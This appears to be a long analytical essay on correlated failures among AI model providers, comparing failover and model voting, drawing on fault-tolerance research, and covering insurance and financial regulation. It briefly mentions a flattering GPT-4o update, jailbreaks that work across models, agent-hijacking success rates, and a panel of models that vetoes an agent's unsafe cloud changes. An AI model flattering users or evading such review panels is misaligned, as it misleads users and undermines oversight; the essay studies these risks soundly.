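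Other quirks in testing can also look like shared ignorance. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill followed the answer letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model. Rotating the options and checking the answer keys would remove much of this uncertainty. The remaining shared errors would still reflect a mix of common data, imitation and similar methods.

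### Whether the errors reach human judgement

Shared model errors would matter more if people adopted them, because a person checking an agent's work would then miss the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively a single oracle.

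That figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so an unlikely outcome shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Three forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if every event were a coin toss. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If nobody could have beaten the crowd, the unpredictability of the outcomes would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.5 between models whose errors were otherwise unrelated.

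Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards both the models' forecasts and the true outcomes. After allowing for the movement towards the true outcomes, the crowd moved only 2.3 points towards the models' forecasts for every 100 points between those forecasts and its old one, and the result was not statistically significant.

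The test could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size observed. The data are compatible with a movement of up to 7.3 points. The later forecasts begin in February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long and the models that Spiro tested did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Shop staff reviewing refund decisions might defer far more readily.

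People may share the models' errors without having copied them. Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, which would fit the common-data explanation. If that is right, even a human reviewer who has had no contact with a model is not a fully independent check on it.

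That correlation is based on only five categories, though, and it falls to 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions in that period. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's launch instead of growing, but that comparison uses only about 60 questions, and chance could easily produce a change that large.

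## Why backup providers handle outages better than wrong answers

A retailer that pays a second provider can switch to it when the first is down, or use it to check the first one's answers. During an outage the backup mainly has to be working, so it hardly matters if the two models make some of the same mistakes. Shared mistakes seriously weaken the check, though, because the second model will approve them.

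### What each remedy requires

Failover needs only a signal that the main provider has failed and one backup that works. The retailer's gateway sends a request to the main provider and starts a timer. If the gateway gets an error code or the timer runs out, it sends the request to the backup.

The timer is hard to set. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a classic paper on faulty computers, that a system can detect a missing message only by waiting for a set time, which requires a known limit on how long messages take. Language models have no natural limit on response time. In *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a test of failover from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, half the answers took more than four seconds and one in twenty took more than 17, so a ten-second limit would have discarded some good answers.

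Unlike an outage, a wrong answer gives the agent no sign that anything has failed. To catch it, a rule, a person or another model has to check every answer before the agent pays or refuses. If the main provider is down 0.5% of the time, an agent that decides 480 requests a day sends its backup an average of 2.4 requests a day. Having two more models vote on every decision would add 960 more requests a day.

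Once somebody knows that a model is faulty, switching to a backup can work as well as it does in an outage. But in the refund example, each agent made 336 wrong refusals before anyone noticed. Restoring the old model might then have taken an hour, so an instant switch to a backup would have prevented only about one more wrong refusal per agent.

### How many copies a system needs

Engineers usually state fault tolerance as the number of copies a system needs to survive f faulty ones.

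| What a faulty copy may do | Copies needed | If one is faulty | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | f + 1 | 2 | Others can tell that it has stopped |
| Give a wrong answer | 2f + 1 | 3 | Working copies get the same input and give the same output, and something reliable counts the votes |
| Tell different parties different things | 3f + 1 | 4 | The parties must agree among themselves, using unsigned messages |

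Fred Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) explains how many copies of a service are needed to tolerate f faulty ones. If faulty copies only stop, f + 1 copies are enough, because the one left still gives a correct answer. If faulty copies can answer wrongly, f + 1 correct copies are needed to outvote them, for a total of 2f + 1.

Lamport and colleagues prove the higher count with a story about generals. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. One is told to attack, but the other says he was told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying. With a fourth general, the loyal ones can settle the matter by majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because a lieutenant can then show the order itself.

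A retailer that collects three models' answers in its own software can use ordinary voting, which needs only 2f + 1 models. The higher count would apply if agents from several firms had to reach a joint decision and no firm trusted another to count the votes.

Schneider's counts assume that each failure affects only one copy, so a flaw shared by all three models defeats a three-model vote. They also assume that working copies give identical answers. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no refund decision, but three models will word an email differently, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

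Lamport and colleagues conclude that protection against arbitrary faults is inherently expensive. They note that designers often save money by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Ordinary failover relies on this assumption.

### Three providers and three models

Suppose three providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year, and a retailer can use any one that is working. If they fail independently, all three are down at once 0.0000125% of the time (0.005³), or about four seconds a year. If 5% of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that affects all three at once, they are all down about 0.025% of the time, or 2.2 hours a year.

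Now suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and the retailer follows the majority. If they err independently, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of questions. If 60% of each model's errors are common to all three, every model is wrong on the same 6% of questions. Separate errors produce a wrong majority on another 0.5%, for a total of about 6.5%.

The 5% and the 60% are assumptions, and much of the contrast comes from them. The next table applies the same shares to both remedies.

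| Share of failures common to all three | All three providers down | Downtime left, compared with one provider | Majority wrong | Errors left, compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0000125% | Almost none | 2.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 0.025% | 5% | 3.0% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.30% | 60% | 6.5% | 65% |

Failover does better than voting in every row because it needs only one working provider, while a vote needs two correct models. But the gap is small at 60%. Backup providers protect well against outages mainly because different providers' outages have been largely unrelated. Two providers that depend on the same data centre could lose most of that advantage.

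The 60% figure is plausible for models. It corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.57, towards the upper end of the measurements for rival models. A correlation of 0.25 would make the majority wrong on about 4.3% of questions. The 5% figure for outages is more of a guess, since no one seems to have measured how much of AI providers' downtime has a common cause.

### What Knight and Leveson found

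Long before language models existed, software engineers tried N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system follows the majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

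More than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two tests. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers.

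The experiment is famous as evidence against independent failures, but its published counts also show that voting would have helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 702 tests in a million. In a randomly chosen set of three, at least two failed on about 37 in a million. That is over 30 times as many as independence predicts, but a vote would still have avoided about 95% of the failures. Knight and Leveson warn against concluding that the method does not work.

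By this measure, the students' programs were much better suited to voting than the three models in the example, whose vote avoids only 35% of errors. The programs had fewer failures in common, and they failed so rarely that separate faults almost never coincided. The longest program had about a thousand lines, so the result may not carry over to larger software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write.

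### Why a larger panel may not help

Adding voters removes separate errors but leaves shared ones. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the error rate that remains however many equally accurate models vote:

remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(accuracy) ÷ √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to produce the models' votes, so it is on a different scale from the error correlations above. For open-weight models from different families, Li and Hai estimate an average ρ of about 0.6. If every model is right 90% of the time, even an unlimited panel would then be wrong on 4.9% of questions. Asking one model several times is almost useless, since its answers had a median ρ of 1.00.

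In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, so no voting method could have given the right answer on those items.

*Odds Law* (2026) adds the qualification that correlation only slows the gain in accuracy from enlarging a panel if each member is still more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the members have in common. The lasting errors come from questions that a typical member is more likely to get wrong, where adding members makes the panel less accurate.

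*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents such questions as a shared-failure state, in which every worker's error rate changes at the same time. Suppose 8% of requests depend on a confusing clause, and each model gets 70% of those and 4.8% of the others wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%. A majority vote of three models is wrong on 6.9% of requests, and a vote of nine is wrong on 7.2%. The six extra models nearly eliminate errors on the easy requests, but they make a wrong majority more likely on the confusing ones.

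A retailer that takes a majority vote among models may get better answers by mixing frontier models with open-weight ones. Of the combinations tested in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, these mixed panels had the most accurate majorities, probably because the frontier models tended to make the same errors.

### A panel that reviews an agent's actions

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. In its system, an AI agent that wants to change a company's cloud settings has to submit the change to a panel of two, four or seven other models, depending on the risk. For example, the panel might stop the agent from deleting the only usable backup of a database. Each member has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and members in critical roles can veto a change.

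| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The contrast between the panels probably exaggerates the value of using different providers. The one-model panel used a compact model, whereas the mixed panel could draw on two frontier models. Specialised roles also mattered, since the mixed panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when given generic instructions. The scenarios were synthetic, and He and Yu built many of the unsafe ones from known patterns of cloud accidents. When they simulated fully correlated errors, the mixed panel's approval rate for unsafe changes rose from 0.3% to 8.4%.

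The median review took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds and used 8,100 to 82,700 tokens, depending on the risk. Reviewing a refund agent's 480 daily decisions would take roughly 4 to 40 million tokens a day. It seems worth using that many tokens to protect a database, but not to check a $20 refund. The panel also blocked 3.1% of safe changes, and each of those blocks is a small availability failure.

### How a backup can give wrong answers

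After failover, the backup may answer promptly but wrongly. Pandey and Singh began their study after an eleven-second outage in which a backup took over and every health check kept passing, but the user had to start the conversation again.

The experiment used 150 scripted conversations in which the user states a fact at the start and asks about it at the end, just as the main provider fails. Running the set five times produced 750 failovers. The backup recalled the fact 744 times when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and never when it forwarded only the last message.

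Failover that forwards only the last message was bound to score zero, because that message did not contain the fact. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells a gateway, call this kind of failover the industry standard. But they also say that LiteLLM forwards the identical request, which in the usual format includes the whole conversation. Complete memory loss is therefore probably less common than they suggest.

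Forwarding the history also has risks. With 100 conversations running at once, an early version of the test software sent fragments of other users' conversations to the backup, and successful recall fell to about 28%. A refund agent with the same bug could decide one customer's claim using another customer's order.

Even with the right history, a different model may follow the retailer's instructions differently. In the SPLX security tests, a basic system prompt protected one OpenAI model much better than another. A retailer that has spent months refining a prompt for its main model cannot assume it will work as well on the backup.

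Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, proposes that banks choose a fallback by ranking models on public test results for the relevant kind of work. The bank then takes the next-best model from a different provider, as long as the gap in scores is acceptable. Ten points is one standard deviation among the 288 models Hudson covers, so a fallback ten points behind is much weaker than one two points behind.

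This is a good way to draw up a shortlist, but Hudson acknowledges that an average score can hide a serious weakness in one task. The scores also wouldn't show that two providers rent the same data centre. A bank must also put each fallback through security, legal and risk reviews, so a backup costs money even if the bank never uses it.

The best replacement for a model during an outage is not the best check on its answers. A replacement should behave as much like the main model as possible while running on separate systems. A retailer that uses Claude through Anthropic might therefore buy the same version through Amazon, which should make similar decisions from the same prompt. That second copy is nearly useless as a check because its weights have the same flaws. A rival's model is a better check, but it is a riskier replacement because it may respond differently to the same prompt.

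### When to stop and when to continue

During an outage, a retailer can let requests wait or send them to a backup that makes more mistakes. If every waiting request eventually gets an answer from the main model, the backup is worth using when

cost of a delay > (backup's error rate − main model's error rate) × cost of a wrong decision

Suppose the main model is wrong on 2% of requests and the backup on 10%, and 876 requests arrive during the main model's 44 hours of downtime a year. Using the backup avoids 876 delays but adds about 70 wrong decisions. The retailer should therefore let the requests wait if a wrong decision does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a delay, which is quite likely for refunds and much less likely for a live chat.

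Engineers sometimes deliberately design systems to stop rather than give wrong answers. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes a "fail-stop processor", which halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see. Two copies are enough to approximate this if at most one is faulty, because a disagreement between them shows that there is a fault, even though it doesn't show which copy is faulty.

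Knight and Leveson describe two early systems of this kind. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Both designs worked because stopping was safe. The aircraft could still land using backup procedures, and a train could wait at a red signal.

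Refunds can also wait, so the retailer could send any request on which its models disagree to its staff. If it used two of the three models from the earlier example, again with 60% of errors in common, they would both be wrong on the same 6.2% of requests and disagree on 7.7%. Out of 480 requests a day, staff would review 37. If they decided those correctly, 30 wrong decisions would still get through, compared with 48 for one model and 31 for a three-model vote. Two models and a few hours of human work would then be about as good as three models.

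Voting can also make the service less available. If each provider is independently down 0.5% of the time, an agent that waits for all three is down 131 hours a year, compared with 44 hours with a single provider. If the agent needs only two matching answers, fewer than two providers are available for only about 40 minutes a year. But it must still stop whenever one provider is down and the other two disagree.

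Requiring unanimous approval prevents more wrong payments than a simple majority does, but it also refuses more honest customers. Li and Hai tested how much the choice of threshold matters, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Setting the threshold according to which mistake was worse reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even when they assumed the models' errors were independent. Allowing for correlation brought the total reduction to 15.7%. So a retailer that knows its models' error rates and which mistake it minds more can get most of the benefit without measuring how correlated the errors are.

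### Using a rival model to detect a faulty update

Comparing providers catches a faulty update at one of them much better than it catches mistakes their models share, because the rival's model has not changed. Suppose a retailer sends a copy of each request to a rival's model and only counts how often the two models disagree. With the figures above, they normally disagree on 7.7% of requests. An update that wrongly refuses one request in twenty would raise that by nearly five percentage points. By the formula for staged rollouts, about 115 requests are enough to detect the rise, and the agent handles that many in about six hours.

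A retailer that checked continuously would need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so detection might take about a day, which is still far shorter than two weeks. Copying one request in ten would add only 48 model calls a day and reveal the fault in two or three days. The agent would still make some wrong refusals in the meantime, but staff could look them up and reverse them. The retailer would also have the signal it needs for failover, and could move the agent to the rival's model or switch it off until the provider repaired the update.

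## Whether one verdict on concentration can cover both failures

A retailer can choose its own backups and checks, but not how many providers the market has. Judging that number means weighing outages and wrong answers together, across all customers. The formula below is only an illustration of what that judgment depends on.

### A formula for the harm from both failures

Suppose n providers each serve an equal share of customers, and each has r(n) faults a year. The fault rate may change with n, because large providers may be more or less reliable than small ones. A share q of each provider's faults comes from causes that affect all providers at once. The harm from a fault is proportional to the a-th power of the share of customers it affects.

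The separate faults number n × (1 − q) × r(n) a year, and each affects 1/n of customers. The common faults number q × r(n) a year, and each affects everyone. Adding up the harm gives

expected harm = r(n) × [(1 − q) × n¹⁻ᵃ + q]

The power a describes how quickly harm grows with the number of customers hit at once. If a is 1, a fault that hits all 1,000 retailers does four times the harm of one that hits 250, and the number of providers drops out of the formula, so only the fault rate matters. If a is 2, the wider fault does 16 times the harm, and spreading customers over more providers reduces the harm.

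The table shows the harm with four providers as a multiple of the harm with one, if the fault rate stays the same.

| Power a | q = 0.1 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

With a at 2, moving from one provider to four cuts the harm by 67.5% if 10% of faults are shared by all providers (q = 0.1), but by only 30% if 60% are (q = 0.6). The lower value is a plausible guess for outages and the higher one for wrong answers, since rival models make many of the same mistakes.

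Shared flaws therefore make integrity failures broad and limit how much adding providers can reduce the harm. However many providers there are, the harm never falls below q times what one provider would cause. With four providers and a q of 0.6, shared flaws account for 86% of the remaining harm. Adding more providers would cut that harm by at most 14%, whereas reducing q to 0.4 would cut it by 21%.

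Part of q is outside the providers' control. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that different models can still fail together if they rely on the same misleading context, or if an attacker compromises a tool they all use. Three models that read the same incorrect returns policy will probably all make the same mistake.

When providers differ in size and a is 2, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index replaces 1/n. Reducing the index from Menlo Ventures' figure of 0.41 to 0.2 would cut the harm by 40% if q is 0.1, but by only 11% if q is 0.6.

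The row for a power of 0 could describe some integrity failures. Detecting a rise in wrong refusals takes a certain number of requests. If a provider pools the evidence from all its customers, a fault that affects everyone reaches that number four times as fast as one that affects a quarter of them. Both faults would then cause about the same number of wrong decisions before anyone noticed, and four providers would have more separate faults to find. This is a best case for the single provider, because it assumes that someone is watching the pooled data for the right thing. It also leaves out the wrong decisions that customers receive while engineers prepare a repair.

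### The case against concentration

The case for a single verdict against concentration rests on how widely any upstream failure can spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that when one model supports applications in healthcare, finance and education, a fault in it can affect all of them. They make no policy recommendations, but their argument applies equally to a model that stops working and one that misbehaves.

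Financial authorities reason in much the same way. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns in the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) that one failure can spread through the whole financial system if thousands of firms share the same suppliers. Shelby reports in *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) that in April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified concentration in both AI models and infrastructure as a possible systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached similar conclusions.

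Insurers have the most concrete reason to treat the two failures alike. Suppose one insurer covers the thousand retailers, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. The expected claims are $500,000 a year. If the losses are independent, claims should exceed $950,000 less than once in 250 years. If one provider's failure causes all the losses, the insurer faces $50 million of claims once in a hundred years. It needs far more capital in the second case, whether the provider crashed or gave bad answers.

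*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using what insurers say publicly. Several insurers cover invented answers and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Munich Re has sold guarantees of model performance since 2018. But Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when one model provider's failure hits many policyholders. They conclude that such losses violate insurers' usual requirement that losses be independent, have no clear upper limit and would cost more to insure than customers would pay.

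Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and colleagues report that insurers now manage the risk of many claims at once by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Insurers therefore distinguish more between losses at one firm and losses at many than between outages and wrong answers. That supports a single verdict on concentration, at least from an insurer's point of view.

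A single verdict on concentration doesn't support a single remedy for both failures. One option that Leung and colleagues consider is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster occurs. The bond needs a trigger that everyone can observe. For an outage, hours of downtime would be easy to define, although they might not match the insured losses. A subtle change in refund decisions has no comparable measure. Leung and colleagues also list second providers for customers, mutual insurance pools and a government backstop. A second provider would help more with outages than with flaws that its model shares with the first provider's.

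Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, noting that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. Their argument gives good reason to worry about both failures, but less reason to expect more providers to fix both. An insurer's high value of *a* also doesn't apply to every customer. A shopper who gets a wrong refund decision, for example, is no worse off because other shoppers got one too.

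### The case in favour

Schneier argues for concentrating skilled defenders on one system, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that one algorithm may be easier to correct. Together, these arguments would support the opposite verdict, in favor of concentration, though none of these writers defends concentration in general. Trout and colleagues add that the large cloud companies have a proven record of withstanding shocks with little downtime. They also consider rapid patching an underappreciated benefit of AI, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and flaws have less time to build up.

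If a is 2, one large provider does less harm than four smaller ones only if its fault rate is below 32.5% of theirs when q is 0.1, or below 70% when q is 0.6. The argument from scale therefore holds under weaker conditions for wrong answers than for outages, although people more often make it about uptime. When most flaws are common to all providers, concentration adds relatively little harm, so better engineering can more easily make up for it.

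The evidence on outages does not meet the stricter test. Anthropic's uptime got worse as the company grew, and Trout and colleagues say model providers have not yet matched the cloud companies' record. The evidence on attacks is more favourable. In the agent-hijacking competition, attempts succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. That gap easily passes the test, but Google is also a large provider, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of good defences than for the value of size. For ordinary mistakes and faulty updates, nobody has published a fair comparison of large and small providers.

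### The case for separate verdicts

Shelby makes the clearest case for judging the failures separately. Rules for trustworthy AI cover whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented. Rules for operational resilience are written on the assumption that systems will fail, and they cover whether the services that depend on those systems can continue. A bank could have an excellent model but no way to operate without it, or a reliable service that gives bad decisions.

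Shelby gives the example of a bank that uses a model to score loan applications and is moving into a new group of customers. The model answers every request on time and stays within the bank's limit on downtime, but its scores become less accurate because the new applicants differ from the old ones.

Trout and colleagues make a related distinction among the ways many policyholders could lose money at once. An outage at a cloud company is a single point of failure. A jailbreak that works on every model, or a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use, could hit customers of every provider. They are somewhat reassured that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider. A backup would help in an outage, but not against an attack that works on both models, and developers have no reason to switch while a flaw remains unnoticed.

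One objection is that either kind of failure can lead to the other. Shelby notes that prompt injection can turn an integrity problem into an availability problem. A provider that discovers dangerous behaviour may also withdraw the model, causing an outage for its customers. Rules that assign each kind of failure to a different team could leave nobody responsible for the whole episode. Shelby thinks this is already happening, because the staff who assess models for accuracy and fairness rarely share records with those who plan for disruption.

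A more serious objection is that a market has only one structure, so a competition authority can't set one number of providers to limit outages and another to limit wrong answers. The layers of supply partly answer this objection, because hosting and model development can be concentrated to different degrees. Several hosts can serve one set of weights, as they already do for Claude, which protects against many outages but leaves the weights as concentrated as before. Several developers can also train different models but rent the same data centre, as Anthropic and SpaceXAI did in Memphis.

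Separate verdicts seem right for most purposes, because the share of common faults and the extra harm from joint failure can differ between outages and wrong answers. An insurer deciding how much it could lose in a year is an exception. Shelby proposes assessing the two separately but managing them together, by adding a limit on wrong decisions to the existing limit on downtime. This is harder for a bank that buys its model from outside, since the provider may change the model without notice and the bank can't see inside it.

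### The analogy with hub networks

A result about networks seems to offer a more general answer. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, studied networks in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. They removed nodes and measured the average number of steps between the remaining ones. Removing 5% of nodes at random made almost no difference, because nearly all of those nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled that average.

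This fits deliberate attacks on availability fairly well. If 50 companies sell access to models and one of them fails at random, 2% of customers lose service on average, however unequal the companies are. An attacker who disables the largest company could cut off more than half of them. Another survey titled *SoK*, on critical infrastructure, warns that one compromised model could affect many operators at once, though it calls the evidence sparse.

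The analogy is weaker as reassurance about random failures. These are mild when thousands of small nodes can absorb them, but three companies supply over 80% of AI deployments. The largest provider also has accidents, and each one affects its customers.

The analogy fails in a more basic way for behavioural flaws. Albert and colleagues removed the failed nodes, but a flawed model stays in place and keeps sending out wrong answers. After the faulty refund update, every retailer would still be connected to the provider, so the network would look healthy while its connections spread the harm.

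The same flaw can also appear in services that have no links to one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a weakness that several services share from a disturbance that passes from one service to another, and notes that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. Two rival companies' models may misread the same clause because they were trained on similar text, even though neither company buys anything from the other. A map of suppliers would have helped someone foresee the Memphis outage, but only tests of the models' behaviour would reveal this shared mistake.

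Whether a failure is an accident or an attack also matters less for behaviour. OpenAI meant no harm with its flattering version of GPT-4o, yet the update reached users as widely as a successful attack on the weights would have. OpenAI, as the hub, then delivered the repair just as widely. Albert and colleagues' measurements leave out repair, which is one of the main advantages of having a hub.

### What the law requires

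Three sets of rules divide the problem roughly as Shelby describes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology risk at financial firms. The UK's critical third parties regime covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the country's financial system. The EU AI Act regulates AI systems in many sectors according to their risk.

| | DORA | UK critical third parties regime | EU AI Act |
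|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | Firms must test their resilience, report incidents and manage supplier risk | Suppliers must manage risks to critical services and tell regulators and firms about major incidents | High-risk systems must be robust, and developers may use backups to achieve this |
| Wrong answers | Covers harm to the integrity of data | Covers harm to the integrity of firms' assets | High-risk systems must meet standards for accuracy, data and human oversight |
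| Status in late 2026 | In application since January 2025 | Nine suppliers designated since July 2026 | Rules for general-purpose models in application since August 2025; main high-risk rules due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology. It also lets European authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. The authorities have designated 19 such suppliers, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

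The UK regime started with the same three companies and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says regulators may gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience and enforce rules on them. The Treasury added five suppliers on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Regulators are still working out how to recover the cost of oversight and want comments by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

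Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Designation would let regulators oversee only the resilience of these firms' services, not the answers their models give.

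The FCA (2024) rules count both serious disruption to a supplier's service and harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' assets as incidents. A stolen or altered loan file would clearly qualify, but a model that scores intact files badly might not, since the service arrives on time and nobody has tampered with anything. A regulator could argue that many wrong answers amount to serious disruption, but the wording doesn't settle whether they do. DORA's definition of an incident refers to the same four properties of data and is similarly ambiguous.

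The AI Act deals with wrong answers more directly, but on 7 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone its main obligations for high-risk systems. When Shelby wrote in July, the change still needed formal adoption. These systems include those used for credit scoring and for sorting emergency calls, where mistakes can do great harm. The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect that only the authorities will see much of the data.

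All three sets of rules are mainly designed to reduce the formula's fault rate or repair time at existing providers. None sets a maximum market share. The AI Act applies to each system separately, so four banks could each comply with models that refuse the same good applicants. The UK regulators have a mandate to look at risks across the whole financial system, but for now they use it to keep services running.

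### An emergency line and a lender

How much each of the two failures matters depends on what a deployment does. An emergency phone line that uses AI agents for some of its calls must answer at once, but when a group of banks uses AI agents to decide loan applications, most applicants can wait until the next day.

Joint outages are especially harmful to the emergency line because its call centres cover for one another. Suppose there are 20 equal centres, where agents take 30% of calls and staff take the rest. If one centre loses its agents and all 20 share the extra calls, each centre's staff have about 2% more work. If one of four providers fails and five centres lose their agents, the staff have 11% more. If all centres use the same provider, its failure gives them 43% more, and callers may wait too long for an ambulance. A power of 2 is a reasonable rough choice for these outages. A power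 of 1 makes more sense for a misjudged call, because the caller is usually no worse off if agents elsewhere make the same mistake.

The pattern is nearly reversed for the banks. An afternoon's outage delays some loans but does little more harm if every bank has it. A wrong refusal does more harm if every bank makes it, because an applicant whom one bank refuses can normally try another. If an applicant tries two banks at random, the chance that a flaw affects both is the square of the share of banks it affects, which gives a power of 2.

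The next table combines the two failures, again with a q of 0.1 for outages and 0.6 for wrong answers. The division of harm between them is an assumption. The last column shows how many times as often each of the four providers could fail before one provider would be better.

| Setting | Harm from outages with one provider | Harm from wrong answers with one provider | Total harm with four providers | Break-even fault rate |
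|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency line | 80% | 20% | 46% | 2.2 times |
| Lending | 5% | 95% | 72% | 1.4 times |

Spreading the emergency line over four providers cuts the harm by more than half, and remains worthwhile even if those providers have twice as many faults. For the banks, the reduction is about 28%, and a modest loss of quality would cancel it. The result for the emergency line depends on how much of its harm is assumed to come from outages and how much from wrong answers. If wrong answers caused half the harm, because agents sometimes sent ambulances to the wrong address, four providers would cut the total by only 34%.

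The emergency service could get much of the benefit by running one well-tested model with several hosts, as long as the hosts don't share a data centre. It would have fewer models to test, and callers in different towns would receive similar treatment. But it would still need people to take over when all the hosts fail or the model is faulty. Shelby argues that a fallback counts only if the organisation staffs and practises it. By that standard, a service has no fallback if it saves money by cutting so many call handlers that the rest can't take on the agents' calls.

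A bank has less use for a second host because applications can wait, so it would do better to spend the money on finding wrong decisions. It could compare two models and send their disagreements to staff, or set a limit on mistakes in advance and stop the agent when it passes that limit. For example, the bank could keep 500 old applications from customers who repaid their loans, run them through the model every night, and suspend automatic decisions if the model refused 15 more than usual.

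Such a test would still miss some of the people who most need it. A bad approval shows up within months as missed payments, but a bank never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. The 500 old customers all passed an earlier check, so the file leaves out applicants whom that check wrongly refused. The bank could find some of these people by occasionally lending small sums to applicants the model turns down, though some of those loans would not be repaid. Only a regulator or a supplier that serves several banks could compare decisions across banks to find out whether every other bank refuses these people too.
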